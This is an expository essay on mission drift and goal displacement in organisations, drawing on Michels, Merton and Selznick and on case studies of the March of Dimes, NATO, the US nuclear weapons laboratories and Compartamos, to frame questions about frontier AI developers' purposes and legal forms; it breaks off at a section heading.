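# Institutional purpose and mission drift in organisations building frontier AI

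## What an organisation's purpose is and how it can change

Mission drift happens when an organisation gradually moves away from its stated purpose and nobody with authority over that purpose has openly decided that it should. Sociologists have studied this and related changes for more than a century, at first in socialist parties and trade unions, and later in charities, government agencies and companies. The idea now also applies to organisations that build or test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several of these organisations began with public promises about safety or the benefit of humanity, and have since taken on large investors, commercial products or government customers. Whether such a change breaks a promise or sensibly adjusts it depends partly on what one means by an organisation's purpose.

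### Mission, mandate and identity

An organisation's mission is its stated purpose. Leaders set it out in founding announcements, charters and websites, and they can often rewrite it. A mandate is the task and authority given to an organisation by a founder, a law, a charter or a government. Managers may interpret a mandate broadly, but they usually cannot change it on their own.

Organisational identity is harder to find in a document. It is what members take to be central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation, an idea that goes back to Albert and Whetten's *Organizational identity* (1985). Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert*, an introduction to their chapter, describes identity as the sum of claims about the organisation's central character, its differences from other organisations, and its continuity with its own history. Members make these claims when they have to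 say who "we" are, and their answers may differ.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American government agency founded in 1933, shows how mission, mandate and identity can conflict. Congress gave it a mandate to control floods, improve river navigation and produce electricity. *Dusty Books* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) says it also had the explicit aim of stimulating local participation and decentralising decisions, which the phrase "grass roots" refers to. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency, traces its growth from a First World War munitions plant to the largest electric utility in the United States. Suppose its engineers wanted a dam that local farmers opposed. Building the dam would fulfil the mandate but violate the agency's mission of local participation. Staff who thought they worked for a power company would see nothing odd in it, while colleagues who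 thought they worked for an experiment in local democracy would feel that the agency had become something else.

So a change of purpose need not show up everywhere at once. Directors can reword a mission while the staff carry on as before, and an organisation's conduct can change a great deal while its mission statement stays the same.

### How a means becomes the end

Goal displacement happens when a means, such as growth or funding, becomes the organisation's goal. The classic case is the German Social Democratic Party before the First World War. The sociologist Robert Michels, a disenchanted former member, wanted to know why a movement for revolution and equality acted so cautiously and left its decisions to so few people.

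In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels begins his explanation with size. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one place and debate, so they elect delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. As the work becomes more complicated, it requires legal knowledge and skill in public speaking, and the party begins to pay people to do it full time. The members, who have other jobs, see summary reports and lose the ability to judge the work those reports describe.

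Paid officials of an organisation also acquire a personal stake in its survival. Of the 141 students at the party's training school in Berlin in 1910–11, 52 were already employees of the labour movement and 49 found posts in the party or the unions as soon as they finished. The other 40 went back to manual labour, which Michels thought likely to turn people against the party. For a former factory worker, party office provided a livelihood and a higher social position. Anything that might lead the state to suppress the party therefore threatened the officials personally. They could argue that it also threatened the cause, since organisation was the only means of reaching socialism. An official could therefore put the party's survival before the revolution and still sincerely believe that he was serving the revolution.

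Readers of Michels differ over how much of this is self-interest. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, stress the leaders' material stake in their positions and call "goal displacement" a rather euphemistic name for the result. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* stresses constraints, namely the need for quick decisions, the difficulty of communicating with members, and the division of labour. On that reading, leaders depart from their own norms without any bad motive. Michels allowed for both explanations but gave more weight to tactical and technical necessity. If self-interest is the main cause, smaller pay gaps or better leaders should help, but if the constraints are, sincere newcomers will end up acting much like the people they replaced.

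The American sociologist Robert Merton found a different form of displacement, in which the means that takes over is the rulebook. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, sets it out in steps:

1. A bureaucracy works only if officials behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to rules.
2. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute and stop relating them to any purpose.
3. They then adapt badly to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
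4. The same discipline that makes the organisation efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases.

Merton compares the excess of devotion to an engineer's safety margin, because organisations instil more than they strictly need to be sure of having enough. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension strengthen this devotion. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, but the naturalisation bureau refused him his papers because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence the law required. He had travelled on a ship under the American flag to a base called Little America, but the bureau said it could not assume that Little America was American soil.

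Both forms can occur in an organisation that handles dangerous technology. A developer that begins to treat growth as the goal resembles Michels's party. A developer that completes every safety checklist on time without asking whether the checks still catch anything has Merton's problem, which is harder to spot because the paperwork is in order.

### Outside interests and new goals

Michels and Merton looked for the causes of change mostly inside the organisation, while Philip Selznick, in his 1949 study of the TVA, looked at the people around it. He studied co-optation, the practice of bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or decisions to reduce the threat they pose. A new agency gives powerful groups that could block it a say in its decisions in exchange for their support. The groups use their position to protect their own interests, and the agency adjusts its programmes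 to keep them content. In Selznick's account, the most important groups were the region's agricultural colleges and the farm organisations allied with them, which gave the TVA local support and in return gained a strong hold over its farm programme.

According to Hinings and colleagues, yielding to these interests deflected the agency from its original goals. They also revive Selznick's distinction between formal and informal co-optation, which later writers on his work have tended to neglect. Formal co-optation gives outsiders a visible place, such as a seat on a committee, and a share in the burdens and public symbols of authority, but usually no real power. Informal co-optation does transfer power, and the parties keep it informal because they could not easily defend the transfer in public. A list of board members can therefore be a poor guide to who steers an organisation, since a supplier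 or customer without a seat may have more influence than a director.

Goal succession is the open adoption of a new goal when the old one has been reached or has become irrelevant. An organisation that completes its task still has employees, premises, supporters and skills. Its leaders can close it, or they can look for another purpose that uses what they have, announce it, and ask supporters to support it too. Tolbert and Hiatt cite David Sills's 1957 study of the March of Dimes, a polio charity that turned to birth defects once a polio vaccine existed. Succession differs from displacement in being open, but the motives can be similar. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that the leaders' interest in keeping the organisation alive explains much of what happens in such cases, though this is rarely explicit in the case studies.

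### Drift and legitimate adaptation

Purposes ought sometimes to change. Circumstances alter, founders turn out to have been wrong, and an organisation that ignored both would serve nobody. What separates adaptation from drift is how the change comes about. In a legitimate adaptation, people with authority over the mission decide to change it, say so, and give reasons that those who relied on the old promise can contest. In drift there is no such decision. Many small choices, each defensible on the day, carry conduct away from a mission that still stands on the website. (Writers on company law use the narrower term "amoral drift" when the pull of profit is what displaces a company's social aims.)

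This test concerns procedure and leaves open whether a change is for the better. A board can openly adopt a worse purpose, and the work an organisation drifts into can be useful. An organisation can also be unfaithful to its purpose without changing anything. The officials who turned Balchen away were following the existing residence rule, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant for a case like his.

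Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that an organisation's identity is relatively fluid, because members' sense of who they are and the organisation's image constantly affect each other. They regard this instability as useful because it helps an organisation change. If they are right, members can keep using the same words for their purpose while gradually meaning something else by them, and can honestly deny that anything has changed. What staff say about continuity would then be weak evidence, and dated documents and decisions would be better.

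A more radical objection holds that "drift" assumes a fixed starting point that often never existed. Founders disagree, or they agree on a sentence because it is vague enough to cover their disagreement. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a research tradition that treats organisations as battlefields, where shifting factions compete for control and the organisation's actions reflect the preferences of whichever coalition is currently winning. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces one line of this work back to Selznick's own book on the TVA. *Power Plays*, which re-examines that book, puts conflict and domination at the centre of the agency's creation. If that history is correct, the "original goals" that outsiders are supposed to have deflected may have been the goals of one side in an existing conflict.

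The objection is a good one against accounts based on what the founders really wanted, but it has less force against accounts based on what they promised. Donors gave money, employees took jobs and governments granted tax exemptions or contracts in reliance on particular public statements, whatever the founders privately thought. A dated promise to identifiable people is a usable baseline even if those who made it were divided. Where the wording was so loose that almost any conduct would fit it, little was promised, and drift is therefore hard to prove.

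### Five hypotheses about when purposes change

The literature on organisations suggests several conditions under which an organisation's purpose is more likely to change. None is a law, and the cases may well provide evidence against some of them.

The simplest condition that might lead an organisation to change its purpose is finishing its task. If this condition matters, the change should come soon after the task ends, and it should be fairly open, since everyone can see that the old goal is gone. An organisation that closed after finishing its task, or changed its purpose long before then, would be a counterexample.

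Resource dependence is the influence that outsiders gain by controlling money, computing power, staff or permission an organisation needs. The influence should be greatest when the resource is vital and few others can supply it. Changes of purpose should then cluster around funding rounds and large contracts, and move in the direction the supplier prefers. An organisation with many small funders should be less likely to change its purpose than one with a single large backer.

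For a government body, the decisive event may be the arrival of a new political principal, meaning a minister, president or legislature with the right to give it instructions. The body may not obey quickly. Merton notes that officials who feel slighted by an incoming politician may withhold information from him, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. A new government might therefore change an agency's name and published aims within weeks, but its daily work much more slowly. The delay might be shorter where the agency is young and small and its staff have no settled routine to defend.

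A vague goal makes change easier because the change is hard to see. If the mission is only to benefit everyone, managers can present nearly any activity as a way of pursuing it, and conduct may shift without any change to the text. If the goal is precise, managers must either keep to it or visibly rewrite it. However, an organisation can also complete a precise goal, and it then faces the problem of the finished task again.

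Of these conditions, weak enforcement has been studied longest. Michels's party members had the right to dismiss their leaders but rarely managed to use it. Tolbert and Hiatt point to a parallel in large companies, whose managers are supposed to represent the interests of stockholders, the nominal owners. They also report the best-known exception to Michels's rule, the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied in the 1950s. The union had two lasting rival factions, direct election of leaders, referendums that members could call, and little difference in pay between officials and printers. Printers also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, so they kept talking about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt caution that nobody can tell from this one union how much each feature contributed, but the union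 is evidence that the slide Michels described is avoidable. On this hypothesis, two organisations under equal pressure should fare differently if only one has somebody outside the management who can find out what is happening and has the power to stop it.

Enforcement can also be too strict. An organisation in which every member has a veto will keep its purpose but achieve very little, which is why the Italian farm workers' signed authorisations did not last as their movement grew.

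The five conditions tend to occur together. An organisation short of money may also have a vague mission and a weak board, so its history will fit several hypotheses. Timing helps to distinguish between these hypotheses, as do cases where a condition was present but the purpose did not change. The evidence is also biased, because researchers and journalists write far more often about organisations that changed than about those that did not.

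### Legal forms

How strong enforcement is depends a good deal on the legal form, and three American forms recur in the history of AI developers.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. To qualify for tax exemption as a charity, it must pursue a charitable purpose, which under American tax law can include scientific and educational work. Its assets stay committed to that purpose, and if it sells a business or closes down, the value must still serve charitable ends. The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing these rules, since members of the public, and often donors, have no right to sue.

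In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can sue them. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and courts give them wide discretion over how to make the business succeed. Directors may spend money on safety or good works if they can connect the spending to the company's long-term interest. A mission statement adds little in law, and an outsider who believed it ordinarily cannot hold the directors to it.

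A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies register, created its version in 2013. A PBC can raise money from investors and pay dividends like any other company, and it receives no tax exemption for being a PBC. The form protects directors who turn down a profitable course for the sake of the public benefit, but it does much less to compel them to do so. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, and the people the company is meant to benefit cannot. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The board and shareholders can also amend the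 charter to turn the PBC into an ordinary company.

Because the PBC form binds companies only loosely, some add a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to hold the company to its mission, such as a nonprofit board or a trust. A nonprofit can do this by controlling a for-profit company, in which case the same board faces both the duties of a charity and the demands of investors.

Frontier AI developers need a lot of capital because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips running for months, and they must pay for the chips, electricity and researchers before the model earns anything. Each generation has tended to cost far more than the last, so even developers with fast-growing revenue keep returning to investors. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so one with these costs has a strong reason to become a company that can, or to add one to its structure.

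### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in size, period and legal form, so a comparison needs the same questions for all of them.

1. What did the organisation promise, and to whom? A promise to donors, a clause in a charter and a remark in an interview do not bind equally.
2. What changed? It may have been the words of the mission, the legal structure, the conduct, or some of these without the others.
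3. What drove the change? Here the five hypotheses compete with each other and with simpler explanations, such as a founder who changed his mind.
4. Who could object? The answer includes people with a legal right to intervene and people with practical leverage, such as employees who could resign, and it has to cover whether they learned of the change in time.
5. What followed, for the organisation and for the people who had relied on its promise?

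## Organisations that outlived their first task: the March of Dimes, NATO and the US weapons laboratories

The leaders of the March of Dimes, NATO and the American nuclear weapons laboratories all chose to keep their organisations going when the first task ended, and enough time has passed to judge the results. A vaccine ended most of the March of Dimes' original work. NATO and the laboratories lost much of theirs when the Soviet Union collapsed and governments changed their defence plans.

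### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who had survived polio, and his law partner Basil O'Connor founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It later took the name of its annual fundraising drive, the March of Dimes. It promised donors that it would help combat polio, and Mawdsley (2016) notes that it depended on ordinary citizens' gifts.

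*Leads Dimes Drive*, a newspaper notice, gives the foundation's fundraising target for January 1954 as $75 million, with volunteers collecting in 3,100 counties. More than a third of the money was for prevention, including a vaccine field trial. PBS estimates that the foundation received nearly half of all donations to American health charities that year, although heart disease, cancer and tuberculosis were each a greater threat to public health than polio. O'Connor's fundraising method therefore worked far better than the scale of the disease would suggest.

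The success of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was announced on 12 April 1955. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that when reporters asked Basil O'Connor what the foundation would do next, he called mental health the greatest problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering a move into that field. Instead, in 1958 it dropped infantile paralysis from its name and took up birth defects and arthritis, and birth defects later became its main cause. According to the Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil*, annual polio cases in the United States had already fallen by 86 per cent, from an average of 38,700 in 1950–54 to 5,500 in 1957.

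The foundation still had some polio work to do, however. Mawdsley writes that few teenagers came forward for the vaccine, so the foundation had to attract them with dances and offers to Elvis Presley fan clubs. Thousands of people who had already had polio also needed care. O'Connor could have limited the foundation to these jobs and let it shrink as the work declined.

David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, published *The Volunteers*, his book on the foundation, in 1957, a year before the new programme. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the book as a study of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills asked the volunteers why they had joined and what they thought the organisation was for. He predicted, for two main reasons, that it would find a new goal and survive. Many volunteers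 valued the foundation for more than its fight against polio, so they would probably follow it to another cause. The local chapters were also branches of one national corporation, so headquarters could adopt a new programme without negotiating with dozens of independent societies.

The change went much as he expected. *Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, a report in a Utah newspaper, describes O'Connor presenting the wider aims to local leaders by closed-circuit television. Don Tibbs, who chaired the Sanpete County chapter, called them exciting when he got home. One chairman's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how all the chapters felt, but the procedure fits Sills's account of the structure, because headquarters made the decision and then told the volunteers. The fundraising methods also carried over. In the 1950s mothers had gone door to door collecting money to fight polio,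 and *Beverly Sills Leads Volunteers in March of Dimes Mothers March* records them doing the same for birth defects years later, with the opera singer Beverly Sills as national chairman.

The foundation carried out this goal succession publicly. People who had given money for polio could not get it back, but the foundation had to ask again every January, and anyone who disliked the new cause could stop giving. Lasker recalled that O'Connor was discussing a new field on the day he announced the victory over polio, and it was not the field he eventually chose. He seems to have decided that the foundation would continue before he decided what it would do. This supports Tolbert and Hiatt's suspicion that leaders in such cases mainly want to keep the organisation alive, though such a motive would not make research into birth defects any less useful.

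### NATO and the disappearance of its enemy

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed NATO's members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, chiefly to protect Western Europe from the Soviet Union. Many scholars therefore expected the alliance to break up once the Soviet threat was gone, and there was some precedent for this. *Is There Life After Victory?*, a mid-1990s essay in The National Interest, notes that the coalition against Imperial Germany had ended by 1920 and that the American-Soviet partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after victory. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's own alliance, dissolved in 1991, but no member of NATO had left or asked to leave.

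McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, compares three explanations for the alliance's survival. Neorealism, which holds that states form alliances against threats, explains NATO's creation well but its survival less well. Theories of organisations add that staff and officials try hard to preserve the body they work for. McCalla accepts this but thinks it insufficient, because NATO lasts only as long as its member governments want it to. He prefers an institutionalist explanation, in which NATO is one part of a broad relationship between the members that covers many issues at several levels of government. A government considering leaving would have to weigh the damage to that whole relationship.

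The usual institutionalist explanation is that states keep an existing institution when maintaining it takes fewer resources than building a new one. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, objects that this is too easy to say afterwards, since any institution that survived must have seemed worth keeping. To predict which institutions would adapt, she borrowed a method from the economics of firms.

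Her argument depends on an institution's assets, by which she means its rules, norms and procedures. Specific assets work well for one purpose, place or relationship and poorly for others, while general assets are useful for many. She illustrates the difference with American forces in the Pacific. A naval base serves very well in one location but loses its value if the danger moves, whereas an aircraft carrier can sail to the next crisis. An institution with general assets should adapt easily when its task disappears, but one with only specific assets will adapt only if they happen to suit the new problem.

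Wallander sorts NATO's assets into three groups:

| Kind of asset | Cold War examples | What members did with them in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| General | The council where members decide, the integrated military command, common equipment standards | Used them for new missions |
| Specific to the Soviet threat | A strategy of nuclear escalation, large forces near the East German border, high readiness | Cut them heavily |
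| Specific to mistrust among members | Multinational forces, civilian control of armies, a West German army without its own general staff | Extended them to new members and partners |

She also says her theory would be weakened if NATO had survived by turning its anti-Soviet assets to new problems, if members had been unable to use the general assets for new missions, or if the changes after 1990 had not built on older practices for handling mistrust.

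The cuts fit the theory. American troops in Europe fell from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members reduced their forces by more than 500,000. NATO removed 80 per cent of its nuclear weapons from Europe and cut its command headquarters from 65 to 20. In 1990 members kept 70 to 90 per cent of their units ready to move within two days, but by 1999 they kept only 35 to 60 per cent ready to move within thirty days.

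The Balkans fit this account less neatly. NATO's 1991 strategy named instability and ethnic conflict as the main risks, but the alliance was unprepared when war spread in Bosnia. Its officers had planned and practised only for collective defence, and many did not want to do anything else. The officials Wallander interviewed attributed NATO's survival until about 1993 to inertia, American determination and a widespread feeling that it must not disappear. So the general assets did not sustain NATO in its first years without an enemy. They became important when governments wanted to act in Bosnia and found that the United Nations had no comparable military command, while NATO had staffs who had trained together for decades.

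Some of these assets were mundane. One was the "silence procedure", under which the secretary-general circulates a proposal that takes effect unless a government objects by a deadline, and governments dislike being the one to object. Equipment standards were another. When NATO began joint exercises with former Warsaw Pact countries, it had to share specifications it had kept secret for forty years so that the fuel hoses would fit together.

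Kosovo also supports a rival explanation based on American power. Observer Research Foundation's *The reinvention of NATO* points out that the alliance never went to war during the Cold War but did so in 1999, over a decade after it ended. But one of Wallander's interviewees conceded that the Kosovo mission was 85 per cent the US Air Force, so a sceptic could argue that it was essentially an American operation in NATO's name. Wallander replies that American power cannot explain the general pattern, since the European Union also adapted successfully in the 1990s while Washington was at best indifferent to it. This answers the claim that American power explains everything, but leaves open how much it explains in NATO's case.

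NATO's enlargement is better evidence for Wallander's argument. The alliance grew from 16 members in 1990 to 26 by 2004, with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joining in 1999. She argues that NATO was repeating what it had done with West Germany, integrating a country's army into joint planning so that its neighbours need not fear it. The officials she cites disagreed about how much anyone had the German case in mind, but they agreed that NATO prepared new members using its established methods.

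Her evidence has limits. She interviewed fifteen American officials and one analyst, but no Europeans, and several of them had helped to design the changes they were explaining. She acknowledges that studying one institution that survived cannot show why others fail. The category of general assets also risks the fault she finds in the older theory, because people may call an asset general only after it has proved useful for something new. In 1990, for example, a critic could reasonably have described NATO's military command as designed specifically for fighting the Soviet army.

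After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO members turned back to territorial defence. By 2017 they had put multinational battlegroups in Poland and the three Baltic states, and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they added four more further south. American forces in Europe, which had shrunk since Wallander wrote, rose to about 100,000 again. As her theory would suggest, the members used their general assets for this, but they also had to rebuild, at considerable cost, the kind of specific assets they had shed. Her theory deals mainly with the difficulty of moving to a new task and barely covers the difficulty of returning to an old one after shedding the assets for it.

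These events fit neorealist theory better than those of the 1990s did. Finland and Sweden had cooperated closely with NATO since 1994 without joining, and they applied only after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of an enemy explains why they applied in 2022, and the earlier cooperation explains why their armies could fit in quickly. McCalla's wider web of relations better explains why the alliance still existed for them to join. Rynning's *The geography of the Atlantic peace* suggests that it also survived because the United States has a lasting interest in a balance of power around the edges of Eurasia. If he is right, NATO kept its underlying purpose in 1991 even though it lost the opponent that had made that purpose obvious.

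NATO's mandate never changed. Article 5 stayed in force while the members' published strategy and daily work moved towards peacekeeping. Each member government could block a decision and knew what the others were proposing. Countries outside the alliance had much less say. Wallander reports that Russia thought NATO's promise to consult its partners gave it a right to share in decisions over Kosovo, and discovered that it did not.

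### Weapons laboratories without weapons tests

Los Alamos and Livermore designed American nuclear weapons, and a third laboratory, Sandia, did the engineering. For decades Los Alamos and Livermore competed to produce new designs and tested them by exploding them, in later years under the Nevada desert. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992, and the Clinton administration extended the moratorium on testing the following year. The Los Alamos Study Group, a local organisation critical of the laboratories, estimates that about a third of the weapons designers left in the years around the end of the Cold War and that about 80 per cent of the production facilities closed.

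The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, responded with science-based stockpile stewardship. The problem, as *The Artisanal Nuke* describes it, is that the country no longer designs, builds or tests new nuclear weapons but must still keep the existing ones safe, secure and reliable. Scientists take apart weapons from the stockpile and look for signs of ageing. In hydrodynamic tests, they use ordinary explosives to compress materials as a real weapon would, without a nuclear explosion. They also rerun old test data through computer simulations and use very large lasers to study matter at extreme temperatures.

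This may not have been a new goal, since the government still wanted weapons that worked, as it always had. But the laboratories had lost their main way of proving that the weapons worked, along with the regular demand for new designs, and designing and testing had been most of the scientists' job.

In February 1995 a task force chaired by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, published *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1995). The task force's 23 members, most of whom had no long association with the laboratories, had worked on it for ten months. They endorsed stewardship as the weapons laboratories' primary mission, with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as a major extension of it. They ranked recruiting and keeping skilled staff as the first priority for stewardship, ahead of any machine.

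The task force members were much less supportive of the laboratories' other plans. They found it ironic that the laboratories were searching so hard for "new missions" when so much work remained in their traditional fields. They thought it unrealistic to use new missions to justify the laboratories' existing size, and judged the whole system too large for its assignments. Livermore was the most exposed, because it supported only four of the eleven weapon designs then in the stockpile. The task force proposed that Livermore transfer its direct stockpile work to the other weapons laboratories within about five years, if conditions allowed. Livermore would keep enough expertise to check their work for a time, but the task force did not think the need for such checks was enough by itself to justify two design laboratories.

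The most ambitious outside mission was helping American industry to compete. According to Physics Today, the task force opposed the Clinton administration's intention to push the laboratories into industrial partnerships. Under cooperative research agreements, introduced in 1989, a laboratory and a company shared the work and the government often paid a substantial part of the cost. Galvin's task force objected that laboratories usually chose a partner without inviting competing proposals, and that the department judged success largely by the number of agreements signed. It also thought scientists far from the market were unlikely to know what a company in an unfamiliar industry needed. It wanted industrial work kept as a by-product of the laboratories' main missions, and dismissed as a myth the idea that the laboratories held useful technology for industry in general.

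Counting agreements is a minor example of goal displacement, since signing an agreement did not by itself give a company useful technology. Congress soon cut the dedicated funding for these partnerships, and industrial competitiveness never became a mission comparable to weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System* lists industrial ecology, the study of how industries use energy and materials, as another proposal of the period. The task force saw promise in it but insisted that it was an extension of existing work. Both schemes made sense in Wallander's terms, since the laboratories had general assets such as computing, materials science and large multidisciplinary teams. But general assets are useful for a new task only if nobody else can do it better, and universities and companies often could.

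The task force also wanted to move the laboratories to nonprofit corporations with trustees appointed by the president, though its members disagreed about including the weapons laboratories. Butler Derrick, a former congressman on the advisory board, told the task force they were dreaming if they thought Congress would hand over $6 billion and let the laboratories do as they liked, according to AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995). Congress did keep control of the money.

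Livermore also kept a major role. In September 1995 President Clinton announced that all three weapons laboratories would continue, and the government built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, at Livermore. The task force had warned that building it there would strengthen the laboratory's hold on weapons design. The mission had looked like a way of managing decline, but it now justified new construction. Spending on nuclear weapons activities across laboratories and factories fell to a little over $3 billion in 1995 but was back above $4 billion by the end of the decade.

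Outside critics had little effect on this. Campaign groups sent the rival proposals from Weida's *An Alternative To The Galvin Report* (1995) to the task force, the energy secretary and members of Congress, along with a letter for supporters to sign. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had more standing, and it told Congress in *Department of Energy* (1995) that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions. But only the president and Congress could change the mandate, and they wanted both a test ban and a reliable stockpile. Stewardship let them have both, which probably explains its success better than the laboratories' search for new work.

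The change affected the staff more deeply than the budgets suggest. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had gone to Livermore in 1987 to study them. According to MIT News, he had previously debated a Livermore scientist who sincerely believed that his work was important and honourable. Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* describes how newcomers became weapons scientists. Yee's (1998) review of the book identifies the security clearance as a rite of passage, and Gusterson treats the nuclear test as a greater one. Taking a device from an idea to an explosion showed a designer and his colleagues that his judgement was sound.

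Without tests, nobody could earn that standing in the old way. Gusterson (2005) reports that many of the older designers retired, while those who stayed moved into simulation and tried to train successors to look after devices they could not test. He thinks weapons design became much less scientifically challenging. Senior managers were more hopeful. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, they argue that the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, and that stewardship builds and tests that judgement as explosions once did. The physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin have disputed this. Critics of the programme have long favoured the cheaper option of remaking worn parts to the original specification.

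Part of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone experienced and cannot get from documents. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". If so, the staff were part of what the laboratories had to preserve, and the task force was sensible to put recruitment first. The argument also suits an institution that wants to keep its staff. Like an older designer, a new simulation expert at Livermore could say that his job was to keep the deterrent reliable, but he could mean something quite different by it.

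### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

None of these organisations had shareholders, so nobody could get rich from a new purpose by owning shares. Small donors paid for the March of Dimes, member governments for NATO, and Congress for the laboratories. Private firms joined the management of Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007, but they worked for a fee, and the government still owned the sites and set the work. At an AI company with outside investors, a change of purpose can also decide who receives the profits, so people may press for it even when the old purpose is still good.

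The organisations' funders could also refuse to pay for the next year. O'Connor needed his donors every January, and Livermore needed a vote in Congress. This gave funders a regular chance to object, though the people affected by the work often had none. Investors in a company, by contrast, have already bought their stake and expect a return. If they dislike the mission, they can press the managers to change it instead of leaving.

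AI developers have not finished their task. Everyone could see that polio cases had fallen and the Soviet Union had gone, which made it hard for the older organisations to change purpose quietly. A company that is growing quickly towards its original goal has no such moment at which it must explain itself. The weapons laboratories and NATO are closer to the government institutes that test AI, some of which new governments have renamed, because in each case elected politicians changed what they wanted from a public body. But the laboratories and NATO had decades of procedures and experienced staff to carry into the new work, and an institute two or three years old has few of either.

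## Microfinance: when charities became banks

Microfinance institutions make very small loans, usually without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. From the 1990s, several that had begun as charities became companies with private shareholders, and economists tried to measure across hundreds of lenders whether the poorest customers lost out. Of the older cases, this is the closest to a nonprofit AI laboratory becoming an investor-owned company, as OpenAI did, since investors could not buy shares in the March of Dimes or a weapons laboratory.

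Donors encouraged the change. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2008) set out the donors' reasoning in *Microfinance Meets the Market*. Small loans cost a lot to administer, but poor households already pay moneylenders over 100 per cent a year and so can afford high rates. Subsidies had made state banks wasteful, and there would never be enough subsidy for everyone who wanted a loan, so lenders had to earn profits and attract investors. The economists think this reasoning relies on claims that may not be true. People often borrow from moneylenders for less than a month to get through an emergency, whereas a microloan lasts at least several months. The most common informal loan comes from a neighbour or relative, usually without interest.

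### Compartamos, from charity to stock exchange

Compartamos, whose name means "let's share", began in 1990 as a Mexican nonprofit lending to poor women, mainly in the countryside. The fullest account of its finances is an analysis by Richard Rosenberg (CGAP, 2007). CGAP, a consortium of microfinance donors, published it two months after the company's shares went on sale. CGAP had given Compartamos $2 million in 1996, so it was partly examining the results of its own grant.

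When the peso lost much of its value and inflation soared in 1995, Compartamos raised its annual interest rate above 100 per cent to cover its costs. The founders considered lowering the rate when inflation fell, but they had little direct competition and could keep it high. They did so and used the surplus to expand, because they wanted to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. CGAP considers this defensible for a nonprofit, because existing borrowers paid more so that others could have loans later, and all the profit stayed in an organisation that served poor Mexicans.

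In 2000 the nonprofit and a group of investors moved the lending into a for-profit finance company, which could borrow commercially on a much larger scale. The shareholders had paid in a total of about $6 million. According to CGAP, everyone involved, including the donors, had understood from the start that mass lending would probably require a for-profit company eventually. The number of borrowers had grown by 24 per cent a year in the four years before 2000. It grew by 46 per cent a year between 2000 and 2006, reaching 616,000.

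Interest rates stayed high as well. In 2005 Compartamos earned 86 per cent on its loans, and value added tax took the cost to borrowers above 100 per cent. Much of this was unavoidable, since the company made unusually small loans and a loan officer's time costs about the same whether the loan is large or small. For every $100 on loan, running costs took about $36, the company's own borrowing $14, bad loans $3 and taxes $11, which left almost $24 in profit. CGAP calculates that if Compartamos had accepted the 15 per cent return on equity normal for Mexican banks, it could have lowered its yield on loans from 86 per cent to 68. Borrowers would have saved a meaningful amount, but the loans would still have been expensive.

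On 20 April 2007 Compartamos's shareholders sold about 30 per cent of the company on the stock market for some $450 million, or 12 times the shares' book value. The company issued no new shares, so none of the money went into lending. The original investors had earned roughly 100 per cent a year over eight years.

| Shareholder | Stake before the sale | Approximate proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The original nonprofit | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
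| ACCION, an American microfinance nonprofit, through its investment fund | 18.1% | $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

More than 60 per cent of the money from the sale went to the three institutions with a public purpose, and the original nonprofit planned to spend its part on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) is therefore wrong to describe the sale as making a handful of people a fortune of $450 million. However, the private shareholders also kept shares worth about $300 million at the offering price.

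### The argument over the profits

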